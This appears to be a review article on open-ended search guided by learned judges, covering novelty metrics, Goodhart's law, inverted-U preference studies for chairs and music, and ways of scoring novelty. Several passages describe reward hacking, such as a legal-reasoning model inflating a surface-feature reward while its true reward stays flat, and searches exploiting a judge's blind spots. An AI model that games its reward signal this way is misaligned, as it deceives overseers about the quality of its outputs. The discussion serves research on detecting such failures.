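# Seeking novelty within what people accept: learned judges and safe open-ended search

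## The problem: new things that people will still accept

Open-ended search is a family of computer methods that keep producing new and worthwhile things, such as pictures, robot gaits, stories or research ideas, without a fixed final goal. Whoever runs the search usually wants results that are new and that people would also accept, like or find interesting. Nobody can look through millions of candidates, so a learned model, called a judge, evaluates most of them by predicting how people would respond.

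The idea has roots in experimental aesthetics, where Daniel Berlyne and other psychologists proposed that liking rises with novelty up to a middle level and then falls (the inverted-U curve). Evolutionary computing added an algorithm that rewards only novelty, which *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) describes at length. The latest addition is the language model, a neural network trained on huge collections of text to predict what comes next. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) uses one to judge which tasks people would find interesting for an AI agent to learn.

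### One turn of the loop

A furniture company that wants new chairs needs a generator, which is any program that produces candidates. Liu, Gao and Wang (2020), in *A Generative Adversarial Network for AI-Aided Chair Design*, trained a neural network on chair pictures until it could produce new ones in bulk, then picked one by hand and built it. Generators can now do much more than produce pictures. In *Mine, Sample, Render* (2026), an AI agent received a short request for a "functional, interesting folding chair" along with some sampled attributes, and worked out the dimensions, the joints and the folding mechanism itself. The company would now like to automate the picking too.

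Suppose the archive, the stored set of earlier designs, already holds 500 chairs, most with four legs, a flat seat and an upright back. When Hung and Chen (2012), in *Effects of Novelty and Its Dimensions on Aesthetic Preference in Product Design*, asked 34 design students to sketch the first chair that came to mind, 25 drew a chair like this. The generator now produces a plain four-legged chair with slightly wider slats, a chair shaped like a high-heeled shoe, and a chair whose legs, seat and back form one continuous piece.

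A neural network converts each design into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that similar designs get similar lists. A candidate's novelty score is the average distance from its embedding to those of its nearest neighbours in the archive. The archive already contains designs almost identical to the slatted chair, so the chair scores close to zero and the search drops it. The shoe and the one-piece chair both score high.

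A judge then scores the new chairs. The company has paid people to rate a few thousand chairs from 1 to 9 and has trained a network, the judge, to predict the rating of a chair that nobody has rated. The company sets the passing score at 5. The judge predicts 3 for the shoe and 7 for the one-piece chair, so the shoe is rejected and the one-piece chair enters the archive. These scores are invented, but they reflect real tastes. The 60 students in Hung and Chen's main experiment put a shoe chair among the ugly designs and some one-piece chairs among the beautiful ones.

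A second one-piece chair would score low because the archive now contains a similar design, so the generator has to produce something different to succeed again. It may do this by altering copies of archived designs, as evolutionary methods do. Or the company may train it with reinforcement learning, in which a program produces an output, receives a number for it (the reward), and is adjusted slightly to make highly rewarded outputs more frequent. Engineers call a judge that supplies the reward a reward model. They usually train it on pairs of outputs, using people's choices of which they prefer.

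*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a closely related loop for text. A language model writes six answers to one prompt. Each answer earns credit for its embedding distance from the nearest of the other five, but only if a reward model scores it above a threshold that depends on how the original model did on the same prompt. The other five answers take the place of an archive. After this training, 100 requests to name a shade of blue produced 40 different shades, 122% more than before.

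### Why neither half is enough

Without the judge, the easiest way to get a high novelty score is to produce noise. A picture of random pixels looks unlike any chair in the archive, and the next such picture can differ from it at almost every pixel.

Researchers know this failure best from curious agents, programs that earn reward for reaching situations they cannot yet predict. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested a well-known thought experiment by putting a television in a maze and giving the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. In theory, such an agent should keep changing channels, because it can never learn to predict the next one. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) measured the effect in a smaller world, a 30-by-30 grid in which 450 cells always show the same pattern while noisy cells show 200 fresh random bits on every visit. After 35,000 steps, an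 agent rewarded for raw prediction error still had an average error of 7.11 on the fixed cells, compared with 2.35 for an agent that wandered at random. An error of 7.07 remains on the noisy cells however long training lasts, so the curious agent had learned almost nothing about the fixed cells, which it could have learned to predict.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) traces the problem to confusing uncertainty from ignorance, which more data reduces, with uncertainty from randomness, which more data cannot reduce. A score based on surprise rises with both. Similarly, making a language model pick words more randomly makes its text less predictable, but according to earlier work that *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reviews, this increases incoherence more than it increases the novelty readers perceive.

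Choosing a better embedding, one that maps all static to the same spot, deals with static but does much less about trivial variation, such as chairs with eleven, twelve and thirteen slats. *OMNI* gives the example of an agent that endlessly rearranges silverware into slightly new configurations that are learnable but not worth learning.

Searching for novelty alone works in some settings, and Lehman and Stanley's experiments are the best evidence for this. Their simulated robots got through deceptive mazes more reliably when the search ignored the goal and rewarded only new behaviour. But a maze limits what a robot can do. If the program describes a behaviour by where the robot ends up, a vast number of different controllers lead to a limited set of end points, and the walls rule out most of the nonsense. A picture generator has no comparable constraint to rule out nonsense images.

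The company also couldn't replace the judge with a cap on novelty, because a chair's novelty only weakly predicts whether anyone will want it. Hung and Chen had their students sort 88 chairs by how typical or unique, and how ugly or beautiful, each one looked. On average, the students found moderately novel chairs the most beautiful. But the fitted curve relating novelty to beauty accounted for only 18.3% of the variation in beauty, and chairs in the middle of the novelty range varied from beautiful to ugly.

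Training a model on a judge's score alone, with no reward for novelty, can make its answers better but less varied. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model by reinforcement learning on a quality reward alone. Its win rate on a standard benchmark, judged by another language model, rose from 31.9% to 48.7%, but the number of distinct answers it gave on a test of variety fell from 5.28 to 2.08. Even before this training, a larger model recommended Amazon all four times the researchers asked it where to shop for a leather wallet. Training the smaller model on the quality reward multiplied by a diversity score improved both measures over the untrained model, to a 55.2% win rate and 5.49 distinct answers.

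Why should approval narrow the output at all, when many different answers may be equally good? Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, put the blame on the raters. People tend to prefer familiar text, so the reward that a model learns from their choices has a familiarity term in it:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, r_true is the answer's real usefulness, π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives that answer, and ε is noise. The weight α measures how strongly people favor familiar answers. From 6,874 pairs of answers rated equally correct, Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 using one model's probabilities to measure familiarity and 0.65 using another's.

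Standard training maximises this reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the starting model. (Such a penalty is an anchor.) The optimum is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma} \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

If α is positive, then γ is above 1, and raising probabilities to a power above 1 widens the ratios between them. With γ = 3, a joke that was twice as likely as an equally good one becomes eight times as likely. A more accurate reward model would not help, because the preference for the familiar is in the ratings themselves.

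This is only a tendency. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models trained to imitate examples can end up less or more varied than their target, depending on the model and the data. But the evidence it reviews suggests that training on preferences reduces variety.

### Accepted by the judge, acceptable to people

Combining the two halves would be the natural answer if the judge were always right, but the set of candidates it accepts differs from the set people would accept (the acceptable region). *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains a small numerical example that applies unchanged to chairs. The generator makes three kinds of design, and the judge's score is 60% true acceptability and 40% something irrelevant, such as the lighting in the picture.

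| Design | Share of output | True acceptability | Irrelevant appeal | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Suppose people accept any chair with a true acceptability above 0.5, and the company sets the judge's threshold at 0.45. All three kinds of chair pass. The judge is right 98% of the time on a random sample of the generator's output. But its false-acceptance rate, the share of truly unacceptable candidates that it accepts, is 100%, because the judge has a blind spot for design C, the only unacceptable kind, and accepts it every time.

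A search that maximises the judge's score will now produce only C, which lowers average acceptability from 0.74 to 0.40. Adding a novelty score favours C further, because C is rare and so has few neighbours in the archive. Its rarity is also why the judge's errors on it went unnoticed.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant split the law into four variants, which *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists as regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. For chairs they come to something like this:

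- Regressional: the judge's scores contain random error, so the top-scoring chairs are partly the lucky ones.
- Extremal: the link between score and liking holds for ordinary chairs and breaks for strange ones.
- Causal: popular chairs tend to come with good photographs, and better lighting raises the score without improving the chair.
- Adversarial: a supplier who knows how the judge works designs chairs to pass it.

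The extremal variant matters most for open-ended search. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define the proxy gap as true reward minus learned reward, and argue that strong optimisation pushes a model into regions where the judge had few training examples and superficial features dominate its score. Ordinary reinforcement learning reaches these regions as a side effect, but a novelty score directly rewards moving into them, at least where the archive and the judge's training data cover the same familiar designs.

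Researchers often don't measure how large the gap is in practice. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) observes that exploring agents either define interest relative to their own history or take it from a large pretrained model, and that neither definition is compared with what people select.

### Three predictions

A search of this kind could go well or badly in three ways, each of which leaves different evidence. In exploitation, the search finds candidates that score well only because the judge is wrong about them. In drift, the search, the judge or people's tastes gradually move away from where they began. In settling, the search keeps producing a limited set of forms, which may be good, dull or bad. Telling these apart requires regularly collecting new ratings from people whose ratings were not used to train the judge.

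If the search is exploiting the judge, the judge's scores should climb while fresh human ratings stay flat or fall. The accepted chairs should also share some feature that raters do not care about, and a second judge, trained separately on other ratings, should disagree with the first about them. *Better Call Reward* (2026) shows a similar gap between measured and true reward in a language model trained on legal reasoning with a reward for surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 reward calls, the surface-feature reward climbed from -0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the two averaged 1.02 and 0.03, respectively.

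Drift is slower and harder to catch because each step looks harmless. If the search is drifting towards a blind spot, the distance between each new batch and the original 500 chairs should grow steadily, and the false-acceptance rate should rise with it. To find out whether the judge or public taste has changed, the company can have both the judge and people score a fixed set of reference chairs every few months. A change in the judge's scores suggests that retraining has altered the judge, while a change in the human ratings suggests that taste has changed. Retraining does not necessarily help. Wang and colleagues argue that judges and generators that adapt to each other often stabilise the blind spots they share.

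A search that has settled produces less variety. For language models, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends tracking the entropy of the responses (roughly, how unpredictable they are), the share of unique phrases and the spread of rewards, and treats a simultaneous fall in all three as a sign of collapse. In the chair archive, new entries would become rare or cluster around a few familiar shapes. If fresh ratings show high and steady acceptance, the search has settled in a stable acceptable region, though raters may still complain that the chairs are repetitive. Low acceptance despite high judge scores means that the search has settled in one of the judge's blind spots.

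In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) asked whether learned models of human preference could guide open-ended search. They also proposed running a search for a while, copying it, and letting the copies continue with different random numbers. If the copies all end up with the same few chairs, something in the judge or the generator is drawing them there. If they end up far apart, the results depend in large part on chance and history, and one run without problems is weak evidence that the next will go well. A single run can also drift for months into one of the judge's blind spots, exploit it and then stay there, while the judge's scores remain high throughout.

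## What experiments show about novelty and preference

If people's liking for a chair depended on its novelty in a regular way, a judge would have a simple pattern to learn. The best-known proposal for such a pattern is the inverted-U curve. Designers had a version of it long before anyone tested it on chairs. Hung and Chen recount that the industrial designer Raymond Loewy recommended in 1951 that a design be "most advanced, yet acceptable". Many experiments since then fit the curve, but it can change shape or disappear when researchers ask a different question or look at people one at a time.

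### Berlyne's theory

Daniel Berlyne set out his theory most fully in *Aesthetics and Psychobiology* (1971). He based it on arousal, the general state of alertness that runs from drowsiness to agitation. Anything a person perceives has some power to raise arousal, which Berlyne called its arousal potential. Loud sounds, bright colours and signals of food or danger have a lot of it. For art, he thought the most important sources were the "collative" variables, which are novelty, surprise, complexity and ambiguity. The word comes from "collate", because people notice these properties only by comparing things, such as a new chair with the chairs they remember, or one half of a picture with the other.

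Berlyne also distinguished absolute novelty, when a person has never experienced something before, from relative novelty, when familiar elements are combined in a new way. The chair shaped like a high-heeled shoe is novel only in the relative sense, because chairs and shoes are both familiar.

To get from arousal to liking, Berlyne proposed two systems in the brain. A reward system responds to modest arousal potential and soon reaches its ceiling. An aversion system takes more to set off but ends up stronger. Pleasure is reward minus aversion. An invented example shows how this produces a hump. Let x be arousal potential on a scale from 0 to 10, and let pleasure be

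$$H(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(x-3)}} - \frac{1.5}{1+e^{-(x-6)}}$$

Reward climbs fastest around x = 3 and can reach 1, while aversion climbs fastest around x = 6 and can reach 1.5. Pleasure, which is reward minus aversion, is 0.11 at x = 1, 0.55 at x = 4, 0.20 at x = 6 and -0.33 at x = 8. It rises and then falls because aversion starts later and grows larger than reward. Psychologists also call this hump-shaped curve the Wundt curve, after Wilhelm Wundt, who linked pleasure to intermediate arousal in 1874.

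The theory also predicts how liking changes over time. As people get used to something, it becomes less novel and moves left along the curve. People should like a strange chair more as it becomes familiar and then find it dull, while a plain chair should just get duller. An experimenter who tests only plain chairs, or only strange ones, will see one side of the hump and may mistake it for the whole pattern.

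### How many studies find the hump

Much of the evidence comes from music. Chmiel and Schubert (2017), in *Back to the inverted-U for music preference*, reviewed 57 studies from the previous 115 years. They classified 50 as compatible with the inverted-U model, five as mixed and two as incompatible, and disagreed with colleagues who had called the model defunct.

Chmiel and Schubert use "compatible" loosely. They test a "segmented" version of the model, so a study counts in its favour if the results match one stretch of the curve. In *Predictability and uncertainty in the pleasure of music*, Gold, Pearce and colleagues count only 15 studies in the review that found the hump itself. Many of the others suggested that people simply prefer familiar or typical music.

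I̶t is fair to count segments up to a point.

If liking follows an inverted U, rising with novelty and then falling, a study that uses only chart pop should not expect to find the fall. But without an independent way to tell which part of the curve a set of songs covers, the model is consistent with a rise, a fall or a peak in the middle. Almost the only pattern it rules out is a dip in the middle.

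Gold and colleagues tried to fix this by measuring how unpredictable each melody was. They trained a statistical model on 903 folk songs and chorales, so that it could estimate the probability of each note from the notes before it. The information content of a note is

$$IC(x_i) = -\log_2 p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

A note with a one-in-two chance carries 1 bit of information, and a note with a one-in-sixteen chance carries 4. The model also gives the entropy at each point, which is the average information content of the possible next notes. Entropy measures how uncertain a listener should be before the next note arrives.

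In one study, 43 people heard 55 flute melodies of about 30 seconds each and rated them from 1 to 7. The researchers dropped every trial in which the listener recognised the tune. In a follow-up, another 27 people rated 12 of the melodies. In both studies, the best-fitting curves of liking against information content and against entropy bent downwards.

The relationship between information content and liking was curved, but only slightly. In the larger study, a model that used a straight line for this relationship and allowed for differences between listeners explained 25.3% of the variation in liking. Replacing the line with a curve raised this to 26.3%.

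Gold and colleagues also explain the hump differently, by proposing that people enjoy learning. A fully predictable melody leaves nothing to learn and a random one can't be learned, so people most enjoy melodies in between. On this account, people dislike noise because it never starts to make sense, whereas Berlyne thought it was too stimulating. Listeners did seem to want more predictable notes when the context was uncertain, as the learning account would suggest, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

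If learning matters, musical training should change how much complexity people like best, but the evidence conflicts. In *Musicians and non-musicians show different preference profiles for single chords* (2023), liking rose and then fell as complexity increased in both groups. Non-musicians liked chords of low complexity best, while musicians liked low and medium complexity about equally. Gold and colleagues found the opposite tendency, with more musically sophisticated listeners leaning towards simpler melodies.

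### As novelty wears off

In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc reported that people rate nonsense words more favourably the more often they have seen them, a "mere exposure effect" that seems to contradict any taste for novelty. Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017), in *A Re-Examination of the Mere Exposure Effect*, pooled 268 curves from 81 articles and found that liking rises over the first exposures and then falls, as Berlyne's theory predicts for initially unfamiliar things.

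The pattern held for visual stimuli but not for sounds. It held for exposures shorter than ten seconds or longer than a minute, and in experiments that collected ratings only after all the stimuli had appeared. Montoya and colleagues concluded that existing models of mere exposure do not adequately explain the findings.

The exception for sounds is awkward because much of the curve's support comes from music. In Gold and colleagues' follow-up, people heard the same melodies seven times in one sitting and liked them less and less, which the researchers attribute to boredom. In all seven rounds, though, they still preferred moderately unpredictable melodies. So "novelty" covers at least two things, how unusual a melody is for its style and whether the listener has heard it before, and these can affect liking differently. A search's archive does not directly track either, since the public has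 never seen most of what is in it.

In *Emptying rooms*, Chmiel and Schubert (2018) played people a moderately unusual piece of music and an extreme one in three weekly sessions. Ratings fitted the curve for the moderately unusual piece but not for the extreme one, which 32% of listeners rated near the minimum throughout.

The curve could still be correct if the extreme piece started so far to the right that three hearings made little difference. Berlyne's two systems both level off, so the curve is nearly flat there. In the invented example, moving from x = 10 to x = 9 raises pleasure by only 0.04. An experiment with two pieces of music cannot settle whether that is what happened. But a company could not count on familiarity to make people like its strangest chairs, at least not within a few weeks.

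### Different questions, different curves

The chair company asked its raters for a score from 1 to 9, but the score depends on which quality they are asked to rate. In *Berlyne Revisited*, Marin, Lampatz and colleagues collected separate ratings of beauty, pleasantness and liking. In one experiment, 206 women looked at 96 representational paintings, 96 scenes and cartoon versions of those scenes. In another, 77 women who were not musicians heard 92 musical excerpts of 15 seconds each. The table shows how each rating changed as complexity increased. For paintings and music, the numbers are rank correlations that control for familiarity.

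| Stimuli | Beauty | Pleasantness | Liking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | Inverted U | Falls (-0.26) | Rises (0.29) |
| Paintings | Rises (0.26) | Falls slightly (-0.16) | No relation |
| Scenes and cartoons | No relation | No relation | No relation |

Only one of these combinations produced the hump. If three companies trained judges on the same music, but one asked listeners about beauty, another about pleasantness and the third about liking, the judges could disagree about whether a more complex piece is better. The correlations are weak, so the judges would often agree about particular pieces, but a search that pushes hard towards higher scores would still tend to go in a different direction with each judge.

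Novelty, too, has several components. Hung and Chen had their students sort the 88 chairs from simple to complex, from rational to emotional and from traditional to modern. Together these three scales accounted for 93.7% of the variation in how novel the chairs seemed. Beauty peaked at intermediate levels of complexity and emotion. But more modern chairs tended to look more beautiful (a correlation of 0.40), with no sign of a peak. The inverted U may therefore not predict how people will respond to a chair that is novel mainly because it is modern.

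Hung and Chen suggest that the hump arises because people want typicality and novelty at the same time. Let n be novelty on a scale from 0 to 1, and let typicality be 1 - n. If liking is proportional to the product of the two, n(1 - n), it peaks at n = 1/2. If liking were a weighted sum, a·n + b(1 - n), it would follow a straight line with no hump. The product is a conjecture, because Hung and Chen measured typicality and novelty as opposite ends of one scale and so could not vary them separately.

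### Results that go the other way

Some of Berlyne's own results don't look like a hump. *Novelty, Complexity, and Hedonic Value* (1970) reports two experiments, with coloured shapes and with reproductions of paintings, in which people found the more novel items more pleasing and more interesting. In a further experiment, simple stimuli became less pleasant as their novelty wore off, while complex ones became more pleasant. That result fits the theory better, if the complex stimuli started to the right of the peak.

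Colin Martindale, who also developed a theory of why art styles change, tested Berlyne's hypothesis with two colleagues in 1990. They failed to confirm it and presented their results as anomalies for Berlyne's theory. Hung and Chen also review earlier experiments in which the more typical a chair was, the more people liked it. One explanation is that the chairs in such studies did not vary enough to reveal a peak in preference. Another proposal they review is that typicality loses its appeal, and may even become a drawback, when buyers want prestige or exclusiveness.

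The most direct challenge comes from a study outside the laboratory, *Sameness Attracts, Novelty Disturbs, but Outliers Flourish in Fanfiction Online* (Jing, DeDeo and Ahn, 2019), which examined more than half a million amateur stories about existing fictional worlds. It measured how far each story departed from earlier stories about the same world. Popularity fell as novelty rose, although a few of the most novel stories were extremely popular.

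Fan fiction may be a special case, because its readers want more of something they already love. Popularity also depends on how many people open a story, whereas participants in an experiment have to look at everything they are given. But a furniture company's customers also choose what to look at, so popularity may be the more realistic test for the company. A judge that learned only the average trend would reject the popular outliers, which are the kind of thing an open-ended search is supposed to find.

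### When the average describes nobody

Most of these studies average over people, and an average can have a shape that few individuals share. Suppose 20 people prefer simple pictures and 10 prefer complex ones, with these ratings:

| Complexity | 20 people who prefer simple | 10 people who prefer complex | Average of all 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 2 | 5.3 |
| Medium | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| High | 2 | 7 | 3.7 |

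Average liking peaks for pictures in the middle of the range, even though nobody likes those pictures best. A company that produced only those pictures would please everyone fairly well.

In *Liking versus Complexity*, Güçlütürk, Jacobs and van Lier (2016) showed 30 people 144 computer-generated patterns of circles, squares, triangles and hexagons for one second each, and asked them to rate liking and complexity from 1 to 9. Average liking followed an inverted U as complexity increased. They then used a clustering algorithm to divide the participants into two groups by their liking ratings. Liking fell with complexity in the group of 20 people (a correlation of -0.79) and rose with it in the group of 10 (0.87). Both groups perceived complexity in much the same way, so they differed in taste.

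The researchers compared two statistical models, one with a single hump-shaped curve for everyone and one with a separate straight line for each of two groups, and the second fitted much better. The comparison was biased toward the second model, because the algorithm had formed the groups from the same liking ratings used to test the fit. The procedure also considered only divisions into two to eight groups, so it could not show whether people fall into types or vary smoothly from one extreme to the other. And two straight lines would average to another straight line, so the hump in the average means that at least one group's curve was not straight. Still, the ratings show that people differed widely, which the average had hidden.

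*Decomposing Complexity Preferences for Music* (Güçlütürk and van Lier, 2019) found the same division in a larger study, using ratings of 25 song excerpts by 353 people. The average ratings showed no hump, and liking had almost no relationship with complexity. The algorithm again produced two groups, with 190 people who leaned towards complex songs and 163 who leaned towards simple ones. The people who preferred simple songs were older on average (37 compared with 31).

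Some individuals' liking does seem to peak in the middle. Güçlütürk and van Lier cite an experiment with fractal-like images that found four groups: people whose liking rose, those whose liking fell, those who preferred the middle and those with no particular preference. Gold and colleagues fitted a separate curve to each listener, and the curve bent downwards for 31 of 43 people in one study and 23 of 27 in the other. So averaging across listeners probably does not explain the whole pattern in music.

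A judge's single predicted rating hides disagreement among raters. A chair that everyone rates 5 can have the same average as one that half the raters love and half detest.

### A bend is not a hump

Even a curve that bends downwards for one person may never actually turn down. Researchers usually test for a hump by fitting a quadratic equation,

$$y = ax + bx^2$$

and checking whether b is significantly below zero. Simonsohn (2017), in *Two-lines*, points out that a curve that rises and then flattens, such as y = log(x), can pass this test every time. The logarithm never falls. But a parabola cannot level off and stay level, so it has to turn down somewhere. If x takes every whole number from 1 to 100, the parabola that best fits log(x) peaks at about 82.5 and then declines, although the data keep rising to the end.

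Simonsohn's alternative is the two-lines test, which fits one straight line to the low values of x and another to the high values. For an inverted U, the first line must rise, the second must fall, and both slopes must be statistically significant. The lines need not meet, because each only estimates the average slope on its side. Choosing where to divide the data is difficult, so Simonsohn devised a procedure that moves the dividing point to strengthen whichever line has weaker evidence. After a reader found a case in which uneven noise raised the false-positive rate to about 20%, he recommended standard errors that allow for such noise. The published version, *Two Lines* (2018), makes the same case against quadratic tests.

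Researchers still treat a significant quadratic term as evidence of a hump. Simonsohn (2025), in *Bending Over Backwards*, reanalysed a new study of 188 workers and their supervisors, which concluded that people are most creative when they use AI a moderate amount. The quadratic term was significant, but the two-lines test found no significant hump (p = 0.81). On the seven-point scale for AI use, 38% of the workers scored between 1 and 2, and fewer than 10% scored between 6 and 7. Creativity rose steeply among the light users, and fitting a parabola to that rise produced a predicted decline among heavy users that the data did not establish. When Simonsohn removed the light users, the hump disappeared.

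That study was about creativity, but a learned judge of chairs could go wrong in the same way. If it is trained mostly on ordinary chairs, its predictions for strange ones may largely reflect the trend among the ordinary ones.

Hung and Chen, Montoya and colleagues, and Gold and colleagues all inferred inverted-U relationships from quadratic terms. Hung and Chen's finding for chairs holds up fairly well, because a relationship that only rose or only fell would normally show a clear straight-line trend, and a straight line explained just 1% of the variation in beauty.

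The larger of the two music studies supports a fall in liking at high unpredictability, but not a rise before it. If its unpredictability scores are in standard deviations from the mean, the reported coefficients (-0.21 for the linear term and -0.09 for the squared term) put the peak 1.17 standard deviations below the mean, so liking would fall across most of the range. When the researchers sorted the melodies into groups, listeners clearly disliked the most unpredictable ones, but no comparison showed them liking medium unpredictability significantly more than low. Gold and colleagues acknowledge that they had few very simple melodies. Their smaller study is better evidence for a rise and fall because its peak was near the middle.

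### From sampled chairs to selected chairs

Suppose that people, on average, do find moderately novel chairs the most beautiful. The company might then tell its search to aim for the middle of the novelty range. The experiments do not justify this, because each point on the curve is an average over the items that the researchers happened to collect:

$$\text{curve}(n) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\big[\text{liking}(x) \mid \text{novelty}(x) = n\big]$$

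P stands for the source of the items. Hung and Chen took their chairs from furniture companies' websites and a book of notable designs, so someone had thought each one worth making. Gold and colleagues took their melodies from existing compositions. A search draws on a different source and keeps whatever scores highest. A program could reach the ideal average information content by alternating long runs of one repeated note with bursts of random notes, and the curve doesn't show whether anyone would enjoy the result.

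Because novelty and beauty are only weakly linked, a search can also stay at the recommended level of novelty and still choose badly. Among chairs of similar novelty, the typical spread in beauty was still about 90% of the spread among all 88. If the judge overrates chairs in flattering light, the search can fill the archive with ugly, well-lit chairs at the recommended level. The same problem can arise with generated images. One experiment found that liking rose and then fell as novelty increased, but that curve is an average over the images the generator happened to produce, and a search that selects among them can end up with images that people like much less than the curve suggests.

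## How novelty and acceptability are scored

A chair's novelty is a poor guide to whether people will like it, so the company needs one score for novelty and another for acceptability. It has to decide how to compute both before the search starts, and the search then uses those methods to score millions of chairs that nobody looks at.

### Distance from earlier designs

The novelty score from the chair example comes from Lehman and Stanley, who measure how empty the space around a candidate is:

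$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Here x is the candidate, μ_i is its i-th nearest neighbour, and dist measures how much two candidates differ. The experimenter picks k by trial and error. The neighbours can come from the archive or from the current batch of candidates. A candidate enters the archive if its score exceeds a threshold, ρ_min.

Suppose each chair's embedding has only two numbers, and the archive holds four plain chairs at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Let k be 3 and ρ_min be 2. Another plain chair at (0.5, 0.5) is 0.71 away from each neighbour, so it scores 0.71 and stays out. A one-piece chair at (4, 5) is 5.00, 5.66 and 5.83 away from its three nearest neighbours, so it scores 5.50 and enters.

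A second one-piece chair at (4, 6) is only 1.00 away from the first, but its next two neighbours are plain chairs 5.83 and 6.40 away, so it scores 4.41 and also enters the archive. With k = 1 it would have scored 1.00 and stayed out. With a larger k, more near-copies can enter before the next one scores low.

Lehman and Stanley leave the choice of the distance function, dist, to whoever runs the search, and this choice can matter more than the formula. If the embedding is sensitive to lighting, an ordinary chair photographed under a red lamp will get a high novelty score.

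### Surprise

A novelty score can also measure how badly a model predicted a candidate. The surprise of a candidate x is its information content, -log₂ p(x), which Gold and colleagues calculated for musical notes.

Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, apply the same idea to phrases. They estimate each word's probability by counting. A program finds the longest run of preceding words that occurs in a collection of trillions of words, and checks how often the next word followed it there. (Researchers call a run of n words an n-gram.) The phrase's perplexity combines these probabilities:

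$$\text{PPL} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i\right)^{-1/N} = 2^{\text{average surprise in bits}}$$

One odd word is enough to make a phrase look very novel. If three words have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their surprises are 1, 2 and 3 bits, so the average is 2 bits and the perplexity is 4. Replacing the last word with one whose probability is 1/512 raises the average to 4 bits and the perplexity to 16.

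*Quality Diversity Through Surprise* (Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2018) defines surprise differently, as a break with the search's recent trend. Its program extrapolates from the last few generations to predict the next one, then scores each candidate by its average distance from the nearest predictions. Suppose the last three generations of chairs had seats 40, 45 and 50 centimetres high, so the program predicts 55. A 55-centimetre seat is novel because no earlier seat was that high, but it is not surprising because the program predicted it. A 40-centimetre seat would be surprising because it is far from the prediction, even though the search has already produced seats of that height.

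Gravina and colleagues tested several algorithms on 60 simulated mazes. The best one added the two scores and also made robots compete with others that behaved similarly. It solved more mazes in fewer attempts, perhaps because rewarding surprise sent the search back to places it had left too early. Success in a maze is easy to check, so the experiment did not need a judge of whether the results were good.

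### Asking a language model

The company could also have a language model rate each chair's novelty from a description. *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) had a model rate the novelty of each research idea three times, from 1 to 10, and averaged the ratings.

This method needs no archive or distance formula, and a good model should recognise that a thirteenth slat is a trivial change. But the score has no stated point of comparison. A chair might score 7 because it differs from most chairs, or because its description contains words that usually accompany praise for originality.

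In *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the judge an explicit set of common patterns to compare each answer against. They asked 14 language models to describe pictures that would suit a given brief. For a brief about time pressure, an hourglass is a familiar answer, while a subway map whose lines branch into deadlines is less so. Their program collects other models' answers to the same brief, finds the patterns that recur, and asks the judge whether each new answer repeats, transforms or avoids them. Using these specific patterns instead of generic ones raised the judge's agreement with the majority of human raters by 20.9 percentage points. Because the patterns come only from language models' answers, an answer that avoids them all may still be an old idea to people.

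### Novel and learnable

Static gets a high score for both distance and surprise. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, propose a definition of open-endedness that rules it out. An observer watches a system produce a sequence of things, which they call artifacts. After seeing the first t artifacts, the observer tries to predict a later one, number T, and ℓ(t, T) is the size of the error. The system is novel if

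$$\forall t,\ \forall T > t,\ \exists T' > T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

and learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t < T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t < t' < T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

An open-ended system meets two conditions. First, an observer who stopped learning would find later artifacts harder and harder to predict. Second, seeing more of the sequence always makes a given future artifact easier to predict.

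A television that shows only static fails the first condition, because once the observer has learned the overall statistics of the static, later static is no harder to predict. A television that keeps switching to an arbitrary new kind of noise fails the second, because having seen the earlier kinds doesn't help the observer predict the next.

Whether a system's output is novel and learnable depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse can't learn anything from the designs, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace might not find them new, but a human engineering student would find them both novel and learnable. The judgment also depends on how long the observer watches. AdA, an agent trained in a simulated world with billions of possible tasks, kept showing new abilities for about a month of training before the novelty levelled off.

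The definition resembles the inverted-U curve, especially Gold and colleagues' version, in which people enjoy what they can learn from. Both exclude the fully predictable and the purely random. But the curve scores one chair at one moment and peaks at a certain level of novelty, whereas the definition is either met or not met by a whole sequence and sets no upper limit on novelty.

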